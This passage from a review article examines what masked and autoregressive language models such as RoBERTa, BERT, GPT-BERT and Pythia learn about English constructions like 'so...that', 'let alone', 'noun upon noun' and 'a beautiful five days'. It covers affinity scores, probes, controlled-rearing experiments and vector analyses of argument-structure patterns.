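- for Q, 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126
- half of each, added together, ≈ 0.147 bits

Both measures describe the model's own predictions, so they avoid the worry that a probe has found information the model never uses. They do not show how the model arrives at those predictions.

### What RoBERTa does with "so"

Only result sentences require "so". If RoBERTa can recognise them, it should give "so" a high probability there and a lower one in reason and content sentences, where "very" or "really" would also fit. Rozner and colleagues tested this on the 277 sentences that their software could process, of which 183 were result sentences. A cut-off of 0.78 on the probability of "so" classified 272 of them correctly, or 98 percent. Always answering "result" would have been correct for 66 percent. The trained probes in the earlier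 study had reached about 79 percent accuracy with ada-002 and 86.5 percent with Llama 2's sentence vectors.

The researchers changed some labels after seeing the results. RoBERTa at first appeared to make 11 errors. After examining those sentences, they decided that three had the wrong label and three were too unclear to use, and kept five as errors. One of the corrections was to "This was so funny that I had to buy another copy", which the original set listed as a reason sentence. The changes seem justified, but the researchers reviewed only the sentences where RoBERTa's prediction differed from the label, so they would have missed any wrong labels that matched its prediction. The changes had little effect on measured accuracy, since RoBERTa still got 266 of 277 right, or 96 percent, under the original labels. Any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.9 works about as well.

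It is harder to tell what RoBERTa has learned. With an adjective like "big", the sentence needs "so" to be grammatical, because "It was very big that it fell over" isn't English. A high probability for "so" there shows that the model has learned the form. But "I was very happy that I cried" is grammatical, and "so" is the better prediction only because people are rarely glad that they cried. The original set had 101 result sentences with adjectives like "big", so at least 82 of the 183 must have had adjectives like "happy", and RoBERTa made at most five errors on them. This suggests some sensitivity to which events are likely results. The low error count could still come from word associations, since a model trained on many examples of "so happy that I cried" can restore "so" without having learned anything about cause.

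Rozner and colleagues tried to test meaning more directly with 31 sentences that contain several "that" clauses. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", seeing you is the reason for the excitement and telling Mom is the result. They argued that if RoBERTa tracks the causal relation, hiding the "that" before "I told my Mom" should affect its prediction of "so" more than hiding the other one. This happened in all 31 sentences. In one sentence with five "that" clauses, the link between "so" and the right "that" was more than a hundred times as strong as any other. Another sentence had two uses of "so", and each depended most on its own "that".

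This is good evidence that RoBERTa has learned which words belong together, even at a distance. The researchers also present it as a sign that the model captures causal relations, but "so" and its "that" are grammatical partners too, like "either" and "or". A model could learn that "excited" accounts for one "that" clause and that the other needs "so", without learning which event caused which. Testing the causal claim would require checking what a model infers from the sentence, as Zhou and colleagues tried to do.

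The two studies therefore conflict only in part. The RoBERTa results refute the claim that language models can't tell result sentences from their look-alikes, but they don't refute the finding that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 drew the wrong conclusions from those sentences, because RoBERTa wasn't tested on drawing conclusions. Those three models are also old now. GPT-5 accurately interpreted most of the constructions in *CxMP*, although result sentences were not among them.

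RoBERTa's ability to separate reason sentences from content sentences is much less certain. Neither type has a required word, so Rozner and colleagues lined up seven positions in each sentence and calculated the 49 affinities between them. A plot based on all 49 did not separate the types, but a plot of the five that differed most between the types on average did. With only 26 reason sentences and 14 content sentences, choosing the most different affinities could produce some separation even in random numbers. In the preprint, Rozner and colleagues took the plot as a sign that the model's predictions distinguish the two types. In the published version, they write only that the predictions "may be able to" do so.

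### Fixed words in other constructions

The same method works for any construction with at least one fixed word. Rozner and colleagues applied it to six of the ten constructions in an existing collection, with about 50 sentences for each. The fixed words were:

- "let" and "alone" in "let alone"
- "much" and "less" in "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty"
- "the" in "The more the merrier"
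- "with" in "She loaded the truck with books"
- "way" in "We made our way home"
- "at" in "He kicked at the ball"

RoBERTa gave a high probability to all of them except "at". *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) later reported averages of 43 percent for "at", 85 percent for "way" and more than 93 percent for the others.

RoBERTa may have learned the construction despite its low score for "at". "He kicked ___ the ball" also allows "out" and "over", which the model predicted, and a person filling the gap might choose the same words. A high score can mislead too. The method hides one word at a time, so "alone" remains visible when "let" is hidden. The model may then predict "let" because the two words often occur together, without having learned that the phrase joins two items on a scale.

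Rozner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give examples of both kinds of error. In a sentence about Alice going to the hardware store and buying a hammer, "hardware" has a global affinity of 0.92. The main cause is the word "hammer", which is related to "hardware" by subject matter rather than by a construction.

The name "Green Day" shows the opposite error. Its two words have a low global affinity until the sentence includes a clue such as "band". In "I saw my favorite band Green Day in concert", both words are easy to predict, but hiding "band" barely changes the prediction, because "concert" is enough of a clue. The local affinity between "band" and the name therefore almost disappears, even though "band" is no less relevant. The researchers conclude that affinity is neither sufficient nor necessary evidence of a construction, and they doubt that it could be used alone to compile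 a complete inventory of constructions from text.

They also tested only one masked model, and only words that are single tokens in its vocabulary. An autoregressive model would need a different method, because it fills a gap using only the text before it, and in "so big that it fell over" the important clue comes after "so".

### Day after day

Some constructions have no fixed word. Phrases such as "day after day", "face to face" and "word for word" repeat a noun around a preposition. The noun normally appears without "the" or "a", which is unusual for a noun like "day". These phrases can describe a succession or a close arrangement, among other things, and linguists disagree about whether they are one construction or a family of related ones.

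To test whether RoBERTa has learned the pattern and not just the common phrases, Rozner and colleagues chose 100 nouns at random and had GPT-4 write a sentence for each noun with each of "by", "after", "upon" and "to". One of the researchers, who had not seen RoBERTa's scores, judged 162 of the sentences acceptable. RoBERTa usually restored the missing noun when the preposition was "upon" or "after", although its training data probably did not include many of these phrases. One exception was a sentence with "automation after automation", where it gave the second "automation" a probability of 1.7 percent and ranked "WWII" and years higher.

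Scores were lower for "by" and "to". The researchers thought this fitted the linguists' view that people form new phrases less freely with "to". However, only seven of the acceptable sentences contained "to". When Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain repeated the test with simpler nouns and 52 acceptable "to" sentences, RoBERTa's average for "to" was 94 percent, almost the same as for "upon". The original difference was probably due more to the sample than to English itself.

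In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) used probes to study phrases with "to". They took sentences from a large corpus of American English and searched for accidental look-alikes, such as "sticking plastic to plastic" and "I don't have time to time travel". They trained a probe on BERT's activations for "to", with no noun appearing in both the training and test sentences.

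The probe distinguished instances from look-alikes with over 90 percent accuracy by the fifth of BERT's 12 layers, and it did well with only ten training examples of each kind. A probe with random labels stayed near chance. Another classifier, given only a fixed vector for the noun, reached about 68 percent, because some nouns, such as units of time and body parts, are typical of the construction. BERT's activations clearly contain more information about the construction than the noun's vector does.

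But the look-alikes also differ from real instances in their general grammar. In "sticking plastic to plastic", the verb has an object and a separate phrase with "to". A probe could detect this difference without detecting the construction. Scivetti and Schneider therefore scrambled the real instances, turning "Go room to room" into "Go to room room" or "Go room room to", and applied the same probe without retraining it. In the first three layers, the probe often accepted the scrambled versions. By layer 9, it rejected most of them. The probe is therefore sensitive to word order, but it may have been detecting bad grammar in general. The researchers raise this possibility to explain why the probe rejected some of the scrambled orders at an earlier layer than others.

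In a third experiment, a probe sorted examples into three categories: look-alikes and two meanings of the phrase, succession (as in "moment to moment") and closeness (as in "chest to chest"). It correctly identified about 80 percent of the examples in each category, compared with an average of 54 percent for the classifier that saw only the noun. The two meanings share a form, so this is some evidence that BERT represents more than the form.

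The choice of look-alikes strongly affects the results. Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, ran similar probes on Italian phrases with "a" ("to") and "su" ("on"), using four models of the BERT type. Besides accidental look-alikes, they included related constructions such as "da agenzia ad agenzia", "from agency to agency". The probes made very few errors when their training data contained both kinds. When it contained only accidental look-alikes, they more often mistook the related constructions for the target construction. Where a construction's boundary appears to lie in the same model can thus depend on the examples used to train the probe.

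Gorzoni and colleagues also replaced the preposition with a marker for an unknown word, and the probes did about as well. The surrounding nouns and the rest of the sentence evidently supplied enough information. In a further test, they trained probes on the meanings of phrases with "a" and "su" and applied them to 100 phrases with "per" and "dopo" ("by" and "after"). Accuracy approached 90 percent in the last layers. But all 100 phrases expressed succession, so a probe biased towards that answer would also have scored well.

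None of the labels in these studies came from the models, so the studies avoid the circularity in Dunn and Eida's clustering experiment. But as Gorzoni and colleagues acknowledge, their probes don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. The affinity tests on "noun upon noun" are stronger evidence of use, because the model has to supply the word itself. The evidence about meaning comes only from the probes.

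### Models trained on less text

RoBERTa learned from about 30 billion words, whereas a child probably hears fewer than 100 million by age 13. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain therefore repeated the affinity tests on eight models from the 2024 BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The table compares RoBERTa with the two versions of the winning model, GPT-BERT. The first row shows how often, in percent, the model gives "so" a higher probability in a randomly chosen result sentence than in a randomly chosen sentence of another type, so 50 is chance. The figures from the third row on are average probabilities in percent.

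| Test | RoBERTa, about 30 billion words | GPT-BERT, 100 million words | GPT-BERT, 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating result sentences by "so" | 99.4 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| Linking "so" to the causal "that" (% of 31 sentences) | 100 | 93.5 | 87.1 |
| "with" in "loaded the truck with books" | 95.0 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| "alone" in "let alone" | 99.6 | 94.2 | 53.2 |
| "less" in "much less" | 99.1 | 52.2 | 2.6 |
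| "way" in "made our way home" | 84.8 | 62.8 | 32.1 |
| "at" in "kicked at the ball" | 43.4 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| Nouns in new "noun upon noun" phrases | 94.4 | 81.3 | 17.7 |

The last row covers only phrases that never occurred in the 100 million words that GPT-BERT was trained on. The model can't have memorised them, so its score of 81 percent is good evidence that it learned an open pattern from a human-scale amount of text. The version trained on 10 million words mostly failed this test, though it separated result sentences from the others fairly well.

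Performance depends on more than the number of training words. Another model trained on 100 million words scored 46.5 on the first test, slightly below chance, and 0.2 percent on the last. Yet it linked "so" to the right "that" in 71 percent of the multi-clause sentences. A model can apparently start to connect the two words before it learns that "so" is obligatory.

Across the eight models, scores on the construction tests rose with scores on the competition's own language tests, with an average correlation of 0.78. The researchers suggest that knowledge of constructions may be useful for other tasks. Better models may also simply be better at both kinds of test. The researchers add that the models were trained on a realistic amount of text but not a realistic kind, and that nobody has yet compared affinity scores with human behaviour. High scores also don't guarantee that a model understands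 what constructions mean. In *CxMP*, small models from the BabyLM competition performed near chance when they had to interpret constructions.

The difference between "let alone" and "much less" gives a clue to how such models learn. The two phrases mean nearly the same, and "much less" was more frequent in GPT-BERT's 100 million words of training data, with 765 occurrences against 439. But "much less" also occurs in ordinary comparisons, such as "John worked much less than Mary". Using RoBERTa to sort the examples, Rozner and colleagues estimated that only about 100 of the 765 belonged to the construction, compared with almost all of the examples of "let alone". The training data therefore contained the relevant use of "much less" about a quarter as often as that of "let alone", among many examples of a different pattern.

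## How a model learns a construction it has rarely or never seen

GPT-BERT did well on "noun upon noun" phrases that it had never seen, but its training text contained other phrases of this kind. Rozner and colleagues found that 45 of the full set of 264 test phrases occurred in the 100 million words of training text, and average scores generally fell when they left those out. The model may have memorised the 45 phrases, or they may be more natural English. To find out what a model can do without any examples, researchers have to remove every instance of a construction from the text and train a new model on what is left.

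Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald did this for phrases like "a beautiful five days", which linguists call the article-adjective-numeral-noun construction, or AANN. The adjective comes before the number, unlike in the usual "five beautiful days", and "a", which normally goes with a singular noun, is used with the plural "days". The adjective is also required, since "a five days" is ungrammatical.

A learner could know such phrases at several levels of abstraction. The table is based on examples from *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024).

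| What the learner has picked up | Result |
|---|---|
| One exact phrase | Accepts "a beautiful five days in Texas", but can't judge "a beautiful four days in Texas" |
| A phrase with one open slot | Also accepts "a beautiful five days in New York" |
| The general pattern | Accepts "an astonishing 200 pages" |
| The limits on what fits the pattern | Rejects "a blue five pencils" |

"A blue five pencils" sounds odd because the construction treats the pencils as a single unit, while a colour describes each pencil separately. "A beautiful five days" sounds natural because the days can be beautiful as a whole.

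*A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments* (Mahowald, 2023) had already shown that a version of GPT-3 accepts the construction. Mahowald combined lists of adjectives, numbers and nouns into 12,960 sentences and had people rate 3,420 of them from 1 to 10. For GPT-3, the rating was the probability it gave to the answer "good" after eight labelled examples. In a related test, both people and GPT-3 rated phrases like "a beautiful three days" about as highly as "three beautiful days". Both gave their lowest ratings to phrases with adjectives of colour, size or shape. They differed on some details. GPT-3 preferred "a mere beautiful five days" to "a beautiful mere five days", the opposite of what linguists had claimed, while people had no clear preference. However, GPT-3 had almost certainly read many instances of the construction, so we can't tell from its ratings whether it was generalising or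 relying on memory.

### Controlled rearing

Misra and Mahowald's method is called controlled rearing. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) compares it to experiments on newborn chicks, in which researchers control what the animals see to learn which experiences their vision depends on. With a language model, researchers control the training text. They usually remove part of it, but they can also alter it. One experiment listed in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) added grammatical markers to English that the language doesn't have.

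Misra and Mahowald proceeded as follows:

1. They took the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, which includes speech to children, stories, film subtitles and Wikipedia.
2. They labelled every word with its part of speech and wrote a search pattern for the construction. The first version found only 29 of 49 instances that they had identified by hand. They revised it twice, and the final version found 17 of 18 in a new sample.
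3. The search found 2,448 instances, in about 0.02 percent of the corpus's 11.5 million utterances. They removed these and repeated other text to make up the difference, so that every model saw the same number of tokens.
4. They trained autoregressive models with 97 million parameters from scratch, three for each version of the text, and averaged the results.
5. They tested the models on 2,027 of Mahowald's sentences, all of which people had rated above 7 out of 10. None of the test phrases occurred in the corpus.

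The amount of text is realistic for a human learner, but the models went through it up to 20 times, which no child does.

Each test phrase had four corrupted versions. For "a beautiful five days", they would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model got the item right only if it scored the original above all four. The score for a phrase C was:

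score(C) = (1/|C|) × log [ p_m(C | preceding words) / p_u(C) ]

Here p_m is the probability that the model gives the phrase, and p_u is the probability it would have if each word occurred independently at its usual rate in the training text. Dividing by p_u corrects for word frequency, which changes when researchers remove training text. |C| is the number of tokens in the phrase, and dividing by it makes phrases of different lengths comparable. For example, if p_m is 16 times p_u for a four-token phrase, the score with base-2 logarithms is log₂(16)/4 = 1.

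### Results with and without examples

| Model | Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (2023) | its original, much larger text | 83% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | its original, much larger text | 78% |
| Small model | full BabyLM text | about 70% |
| Small model | all detected instances removed | 47% |
| Small model | instances changed to "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |
| Statistics on sequences of two or four words | full BabyLM text | 0% |

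The two large models are not strictly comparable with the others, because Misra and Mahowald had to score them without the correction for word frequency.

Removing the construction from the training data lowered the small model's score by about 23 points, so examples help, but the model kept most of its ability without them. The models based on short word sequences always gave at least one corrupted version a higher score than the original, so such simple statistics can't explain the result.

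The chance level is 20 percent, rather than the 6.25 percent that Misra and Mahowald give. Their figure, (1/2)⁴, would be correct if the four comparisons were independent, like four coin tosses, but all four involve the same original phrase. If a model gave the five versions random scores, each would be equally likely to score highest, so the original would win 20 percent of the time. The model without examples is therefore 27 points above chance instead of about 41, which is still a large margin.

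The scrambled versions provide a better comparison than chance. Misra and Mahowald trained one model on text in which every instance of the construction had the order "five beautiful a days", and it preferred this order to corruptions of it only 37 percent of the time. A model trained with no detected examples of the real construction did better on it than this model did on the made-up order after more than 2,000 examples. Other parts of English must support the real construction in ways they don't support the made-up one.

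This argument would be weaker if the search had missed many instances. Misra and Mahowald therefore simulated a search that had missed 300, by changing 300 of the 2,448 instances in the full text to a wrong order. If 300 stray examples were enough to teach a pattern, the model should have become better at the wrong order, but its results hardly changed. The simulation isn't quite equivalent to the real case, because the 300 scrambled phrases appeared alongside more than 2,100 correct ones that could counteract them, whereas any instances left in the stripped text did not. A sample of 18 is also too small to show that the search missed at most 300.

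The models' scores also followed the human ratings for different kinds of adjective. Even the model trained without examples gave lower scores to phrases with adjectives like "blue" and "large". It could have learned which adjectives tend to come before numbers from phrases like "the beautiful five days", which were still in its training text. The lower scores therefore don't show that it could distinguish describing a group from describing its members. Misra and Mahowald note that they tested only form, not interpretation.

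### Which sentences helped

To find the source of this support, Misra and Mahowald removed other patterns along with the construction and trained new models. They then measured the average score of the well-formed phrases.

| What they also removed | Example | Instances | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sequence after "the" and similar words | the beautiful five days | 15,781 | almost none |
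| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural noun | a few plums | 55,373 | large |
| The previous group, plus plural measures with a singular verb | six months is a long time | 62,744 | large |
| "A" or "an" before an adjective, until it was as rare as before a number | a nice day | 571,874 | large |
| Random sentences that fit none of these patterns | | as much text as in the previous row | small |

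Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" from the training text made almost no difference, which is surprising because they look most like the construction. Sentences like "A few days is all we need" matter more, perhaps because they share the construction's two oddities: "a" introduces a plural noun, and the whole phrase counts as singular. Removing them made new instances of the construction 36.5 percent less likely on average. The loss of text alone can't explain this drop, because removing far more text at random reduced the likelihood less.

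The result for "a" before an adjective may reflect only which words usually follow "a". In the original text, adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers did. Two of the four corrupted versions, "a five beautiful days" and "a five days", have a number directly after "a", so a model could reject them for that reason alone. Removing cases of "a" before an adjective also had a large effect on the model based on four-word sequences, which the other removals hardly affected. What usually follows "a" may therefore account for part of the 47 percent. The effect of "a few days" is better evidence of abstraction, because the four-word model didn't show it. Misra and Mahowald report these effects as changes in score, which don't show how far accuracy would have fallen.

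Removing the related patterns did much less harm when the training text still contained the construction. Direct examples could mostly replace those patterns, though singular measures still helped.

Variety in the examples also mattered. Some of the 2,448 instances were close to fixed phrases. "A great many things" occurred 42 times, while "a massive 108 years" occurred once. Misra and Mahowald split the instances into two halves of 1,224, one with varied words in the slots and one with more repetition. Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new instances. This held when the instances were split by variety in the adjective, the noun or all three slots together, but not in the number alone. Construction grammarians have long proposed that people learn this way, inferring that a slot is open when they hear many different words in it.

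Misra and Mahowald describe their result as an existence proof that a general learner can acquire a rare construction partly from more common ones. They add that it fits both construction grammar and theories that derive rare structures from frequent ones. Researchers have since used controlled rearing to study other questions, including the choice between "gave him a book" and "gave a book to him".

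### Surprising though it may be

The idea that a model might learn rare patterns from common ones came partly from the linguist Christopher Potts, who studied phrases like "surprising though it may be", a reordering of "though it may be surprising". In *Characterizing English Preposing in PP constructions*, Potts (2024) estimates that about 0.03 percent of written English sentences contain the construction, compared with 12 percent for restrictive relative clauses such as "the book that I read". The estimate is rough because it relies on nine examples among 2,000 sentences from a broad search, but the construction is clearly rare.

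English speakers still have firm judgments about it. They accept it with "though" and "as" but reject it with "although", as in "surprising although it may be". They also accept versions in which the adjective belongs to a more deeply embedded clause, as in "happy though they said that we knew that we were". In 7.6 billion sentences, Potts found only 58 examples that crossed the boundary of a clause with its own tensed verb, and three that crossed two.

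Any theory of learning has to explain why people reject "although" in this construction but accept the construction when it stretches over two clauses, even though they don't hear the first and practically never hear the second. A learner who only remembered what had occurred would treat both cases alike. Linguists often explain such differences by innate knowledge, so Potts checked whether models without built-in grammar could learn the construction.

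The main test used Pythia-12B, an open autoregressive model from 2023, and variants of 33 sentences. It compared the surprisal of "with" in two contexts:

- "Happy though we were **with** the idea"
- "Though we were **with** the idea"

In the first phrase, "happy" at the front explains why no adjective follows "were", so "with" should be less surprising there. It was, even after Potts inserted "they said that we knew that" to separate "happy" from its usual place. Potts also tested whether a second "happy" was surprising in "Happy though we were happy". The expected effect appeared in short phrases but reversed in long ones, so the model may partly lose information about the adjective over longer distances.

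To test the choice of "though", Potts hid that word and looked at BERT's predictions. In the ordinary word order, "although" was on average less surprising than "as" or "though", but it became extremely surprising when the adjective came first. BERT's top prediction was "as" in 30 of the 33 short phrases. The preference for "as" and "though" weakened when Potts added one clause and mostly disappeared with two.

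Potts argues that a construction's rarity alone can't prove that learning it requires innate knowledge specific to it, because these models learn it with only general learning mechanisms. The argument is sound but limited, because the models had much more evidence than people do. Potts estimates that Pythia's training text contained around 1.3 million instances of the construction, while he had encountered between 2,500 and 11,500 by the age of 23. Misra and Mahowald's experiment is stronger on this point because their models learned from only 100 million words.

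In a preprint, Potts suggested that comparatives like "They are happier than we are" "may be the key to all of this". Such comparatives are extremely common, and like "happy though we were", they have a gap where an adjective would normally follow the verb. A learner who understood the gap in comparatives would already know much of what the other construction requires. The published article omits this remark, although it still puts comparatives first in a list of related patterns. Potts did not test the conjecture, which would require removing comparatives from a training text.

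### Searching without a hypothesis

Misra and Mahowald could only test the patterns they thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead searched the whole training text for sentences that help models learn grammatical phenomena. They studied 15 phenomena, such as agreement and reflexive pronouns, in models with 67 million parameters trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They built on an experiment by Patil and colleagues (2024), who removed the direct examples of each phenomenon and found that models could still learn it.

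Dai and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without a particular training sentence. Let f be a penalty that grows when the model prefers ungrammatical sentences to grammatical ones. Removing sentence i from a text of N sentences changes f by approximately:

(1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on sentence i (how that error changes as the model's parameters change), q is the gradient of the penalty f, and H describes the curvature of the average training error. A positive score means that the sentence supports the correct preference. Dai and colleagues also adjusted the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

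For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5 percent of the text. For the choice between "this sketch" and "this sketches", one such sentence was "It is not positioned to compete with those products."

The formula is only an approximation for neural networks, so they checked it by retraining. Removing the 60,000 sentences always lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on the others.

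The influential sentences typically shared almost five times as much grammatical structure with the phenomenon as random sentences did, but only slightly more vocabulary. This supports Misra and Mahowald's conclusion that models learn from structurally related sentences, and extends it to more phenomena. It does not replicate their result, because the 15 phenomena are mostly ordinary grammar rather than rare constructions. The largest losses also tended to occur where the models had barely learned the phenomenon to begin with. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand whether their filters had missed any direct examples.

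*Under the Influence* (2026) describes experiments that remove up to 5.6 billion tokens from the training data, confirm that a model learned a phenomenon from the removed text, and then test whether influence functions can identify that text.

Oba and colleagues (2024), however, found that models did not learn well from indirect evidence. They added invented words to the training text. A model that had seen an invented word as the subject of "loves herself" learned that the combination was grammatical, but a model given only indirect clues about the word did not. Models may do better with "a beautiful five days" because they have plenty of other evidence about its familiar words and have to combine patterns they already know, whereas Oba and colleagues' models had to work out the grammar of a new word from a few sentences.

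## Whether a sentence pattern carries meaning apart from its verb

Misra and Mahowald tested whether models accept phrases like "a beautiful five days", not what models take them to mean. With argument structure constructions, meaning is the main issue, because their form is ordinary English. Goldberg argued that in "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino", the idea of causing motion comes from the pattern and not from the verb. A language model that had learned this should find the same meaning in the pattern whatever the verb. Double-object, caused-motion and resultative sentences appear in most of the experiments, and removal sentences in two of them:

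| Pattern | Example | Meaning of the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Double-object | Chris threw Linda the pencil | X causes Y to receive Z |
| Caused-motion | Pat threw the key onto the roof | X causes Y to move along path Z |
| Resultative | She painted the wall red | X causes Y to become Z |
| Removal | She took it from him | X causes Y to move away from Z |

The removal pattern is close to the caused-motion pattern, but its last phrase names the place or person that the object leaves.

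### Experiments on people

In 1970, Healy and Miller asked people to sort sentences by meaning. People grouped them by verb more often than by subject, and Healy and Miller concluded that the verb is the main source of a sentence's meaning. In *The Contribution of Argument Structure Constructions to Sentence Meaning*, Bencini and Goldberg (2000) compared the verb with the sentence pattern instead. They combined "throw", "get", "slice" and "take" with each of four patterns: double-object, caused-motion, resultative and plain transitive ("Anita threw the hammer"). Seventeen people sorted the 16 sentences into four piles by overall meaning. Sorting by verb would put all the "throw" sentences together, while sorting by pattern would put "Chris threw Linda the pencil" with "Jennifer sliced Terry an apple".

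Later accounts differ on whether people sorted the sentences more by pattern or by verb. According to one, the piles were closer on average to a sort by pattern, while according to another, people were equally likely to sort either way. The accounts may differ because Bencini and Goldberg ran the experiment twice with slightly different instructions and got significantly different results. Still, many people sorted by pattern, even though the repeated verb was the easiest thing to sort by.

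Because people have time to reason while they sort cards, Johnson and Goldberg (2013), in *Evidence for automatic accessing of constructional meaning*, designed the faster test with sentences like "He daxed her the norp". Forty students took the test, and a matching sentence sped up their responses to all three kinds of target verb: those that are very common in the pattern, less common ones, and those like "transferred", which fit its meaning but rarely occur in it.

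### Sorting sentences by their vectors

In *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) adapted both experiments for language models. For the sorting task they used RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion tokens, and four models of the same type trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens.

1. They used templates to generate 1,000 sets of 16 sentences, each combining four verbs with Bencini and Goldberg's four patterns. Sentences with the same pattern shared no content words.
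2. They represented each sentence by the average of the model's vectors for its tokens, taken from the second-to-last layer.
3. A clustering algorithm merged the nearest sentences until four groups remained.
4. They counted how many sentences would have to change groups to produce a perfect sort by verb, and how many to produce a perfect sort by pattern.

Each count runs from 0 to 12. If the groups match the verbs exactly, the verb count is 0. The pattern count is then 12, because each group contains one sentence of each pattern and only four of the 16 sentences can stay where they are.

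The model trained on 1 million tokens sorted sentences more by verb than by pattern. Models trained on 10 million tokens or more sorted more by pattern, and this tendency grew with the amount of training text. Li and colleagues compare this with a study of 110 Chinese learners of English, in which beginners sorted by verb and advanced learners by pattern. They plot the sizes of the differences without listing them, and report that all were significant at p < .001, a level that even a small difference could reach with 1,000 sets of sentences.

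Models also grouped German, Italian and Spanish sentences more by pattern than by verb. People were less consistent. German speakers mostly sorted by verb, and Spanish speakers were about evenly split. But Li and colleagues had only one set of sentences for each of these languages, so they draw no statistical conclusion from them.

The comparison with people is imperfect because Bencini and Goldberg told them to sort by meaning, whereas a clustering algorithm groups whatever vectors are close together. Sentences with the same pattern also have the same form. Double-object sentences in these sets mention two people by name, for example, and caused-motion sentences contain a preposition like "onto". Averaging over all the tokens also dilutes the verb, which is only one word in seven in "Pat threw the keys onto the roof". Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the least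 training sorted by verb under the same procedure. But a model that had learned the form of the four patterns and nothing about their meaning could still group the sentences by pattern. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* therefore counts the experiment as evidence that models recognise structure, not that they grasp meaning.

### Real verbs in nonsense sentences

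For their second experiment, Li and colleagues kept Johnson and Goldberg's four patterns but filled them with random real words, because a model may behave unpredictably when it meets a word it has never seen. They generated 5,000 sentences for each pattern, such as:

- "She traded her the epicenter" (double-object)
- "He registered it on the diamond" (caused-motion)
- "He cut it seasonal" (resultative)
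- "He declined it from her" (removal)

Every verb was equally likely to appear in every pattern, so the verbs' own meanings could not produce a difference between patterns.

The researchers then took RoBERTa's vector for the verb in each sentence and measured how far it was from the vectors of four typical verbs: "gave", "put", "made" and "took". They had calculated these by averaging each typical verb's vectors over its uses in 4 million words of British English. The distance between vectors u and v was the ordinary Euclidean one:

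d(u, v) = √ Σ (uᵢ − vᵢ)²

If the double-object pattern adds the idea of transfer, "traded" in "She traded her the epicenter" should be closer to "gave" than to the other three verbs. On average, verbs were significantly closer to the typical verb of the pattern they appeared in (p < .001). The matching verb was the nearest of the four for every pattern. With the less common verbs "handed", "placed", "turned" and "removed", the matching verb was always the nearest or second nearest. Here too, the paper gives the distances only in charts.

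A few dimensions with very large values can dominate distances between a model's vectors. Li and colleagues therefore rescaled every dimension to the same mean and spread and repeated both experiments, but the results changed little. Prepositions could also have contributed to the effect, since "from" appears only in the removal sentences, but the effect also appeared in the double-object and resultative sentences, which contain no such word.

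The result also bears on *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023), which suggested that the weights a model uses to combine words might be unable to hold the meanings of open patterns. A model can store a word's meaning in the fixed vector with which it starts processing that word, but almost any word can fill the slots of an open pattern, so the pattern's meaning would have to be stored in those weights. In Li and colleagues' experiment, "traded" starts with the same fixed vector in every sentence, so whatever moves it towards "gave" must come from how the model combines it with its neighbours.

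It is less clear that this shift is a change in meaning, because a model's vector for a word also contains information about the surrounding words and grammar. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 87 percent of the uses of "give" are in the double-object pattern. Their averaged vector for "gave" may therefore reflect the fact that a person and then a thing usually follow the verb, as well as the idea of transfer. The vector for "traded" could be close to it only because the same kinds of words follow "traded" in the test sentences.

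Johnson and Goldberg's third kind of target verb, such as "transferred", would have helped here. "Transferred" has the right meaning but seldom occurs in the double-object pattern, so its vector should contain much less information about that pattern. Li and colleagues left out this condition because one of its four verbs, "ousted", was too rare. "Handed" doesn't solve the problem, since it also occurs in the double-object pattern.

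Even if the vector for "traded" contains the idea of transfer, the model might not use it. The students' reaction times were part of their behavior, but researchers calculated the distance between two vectors, and the model's predictions might be the same if that distance were different. Li and colleagues suggested testing whether a model infers from a double-object sentence that somebody received something. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs* (2025) contains broadly similar inference questions. One asks how "The magician levitated the rabbit into the hat" relates to a statement that the magician placed the rabbit on the table, and the correct answer is that they contradict each other.

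### BERT, layer by layer

Li and colleagues used artificial sentences and a single layer of each model. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) examined all 12 layers of BERT using 800 sentences from published fiction, 200 for each of four patterns: double-object, caused-motion, resultative, and the "way" construction, as in "He fought his way to the top".

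They first measured how well the four groups separate. For each layer, they took BERT's vector for a marker that it adds at the start of every sentence. They subtracted the average distance between sentences with different patterns from the average distance between sentences with the same pattern, and adjusted for the number of dimensions. A value of 0 means the groups overlap completely, and on this measure's usual scale −1 means perfect separation. The best value was about −0.072, in layer 4, which is a weak separation but visible in their plots. The groups overlapped slightly more in later layers.

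Probes gave much stronger results. Liu and Wu trained them to identify a sentence's pattern from the vector of a single token, such as the subject, verb or object. Accuracy was near chance (25 percent) in layer 1 but exceeded 90 percent for every kind of token from layer 2 onward.

The sudden rise is puzzling because the object in every "way" sentence is the word "way", which a probe should be able to detect in any layer. A probe that detected only that word and chose at random among the other three patterns would be right about half the time.

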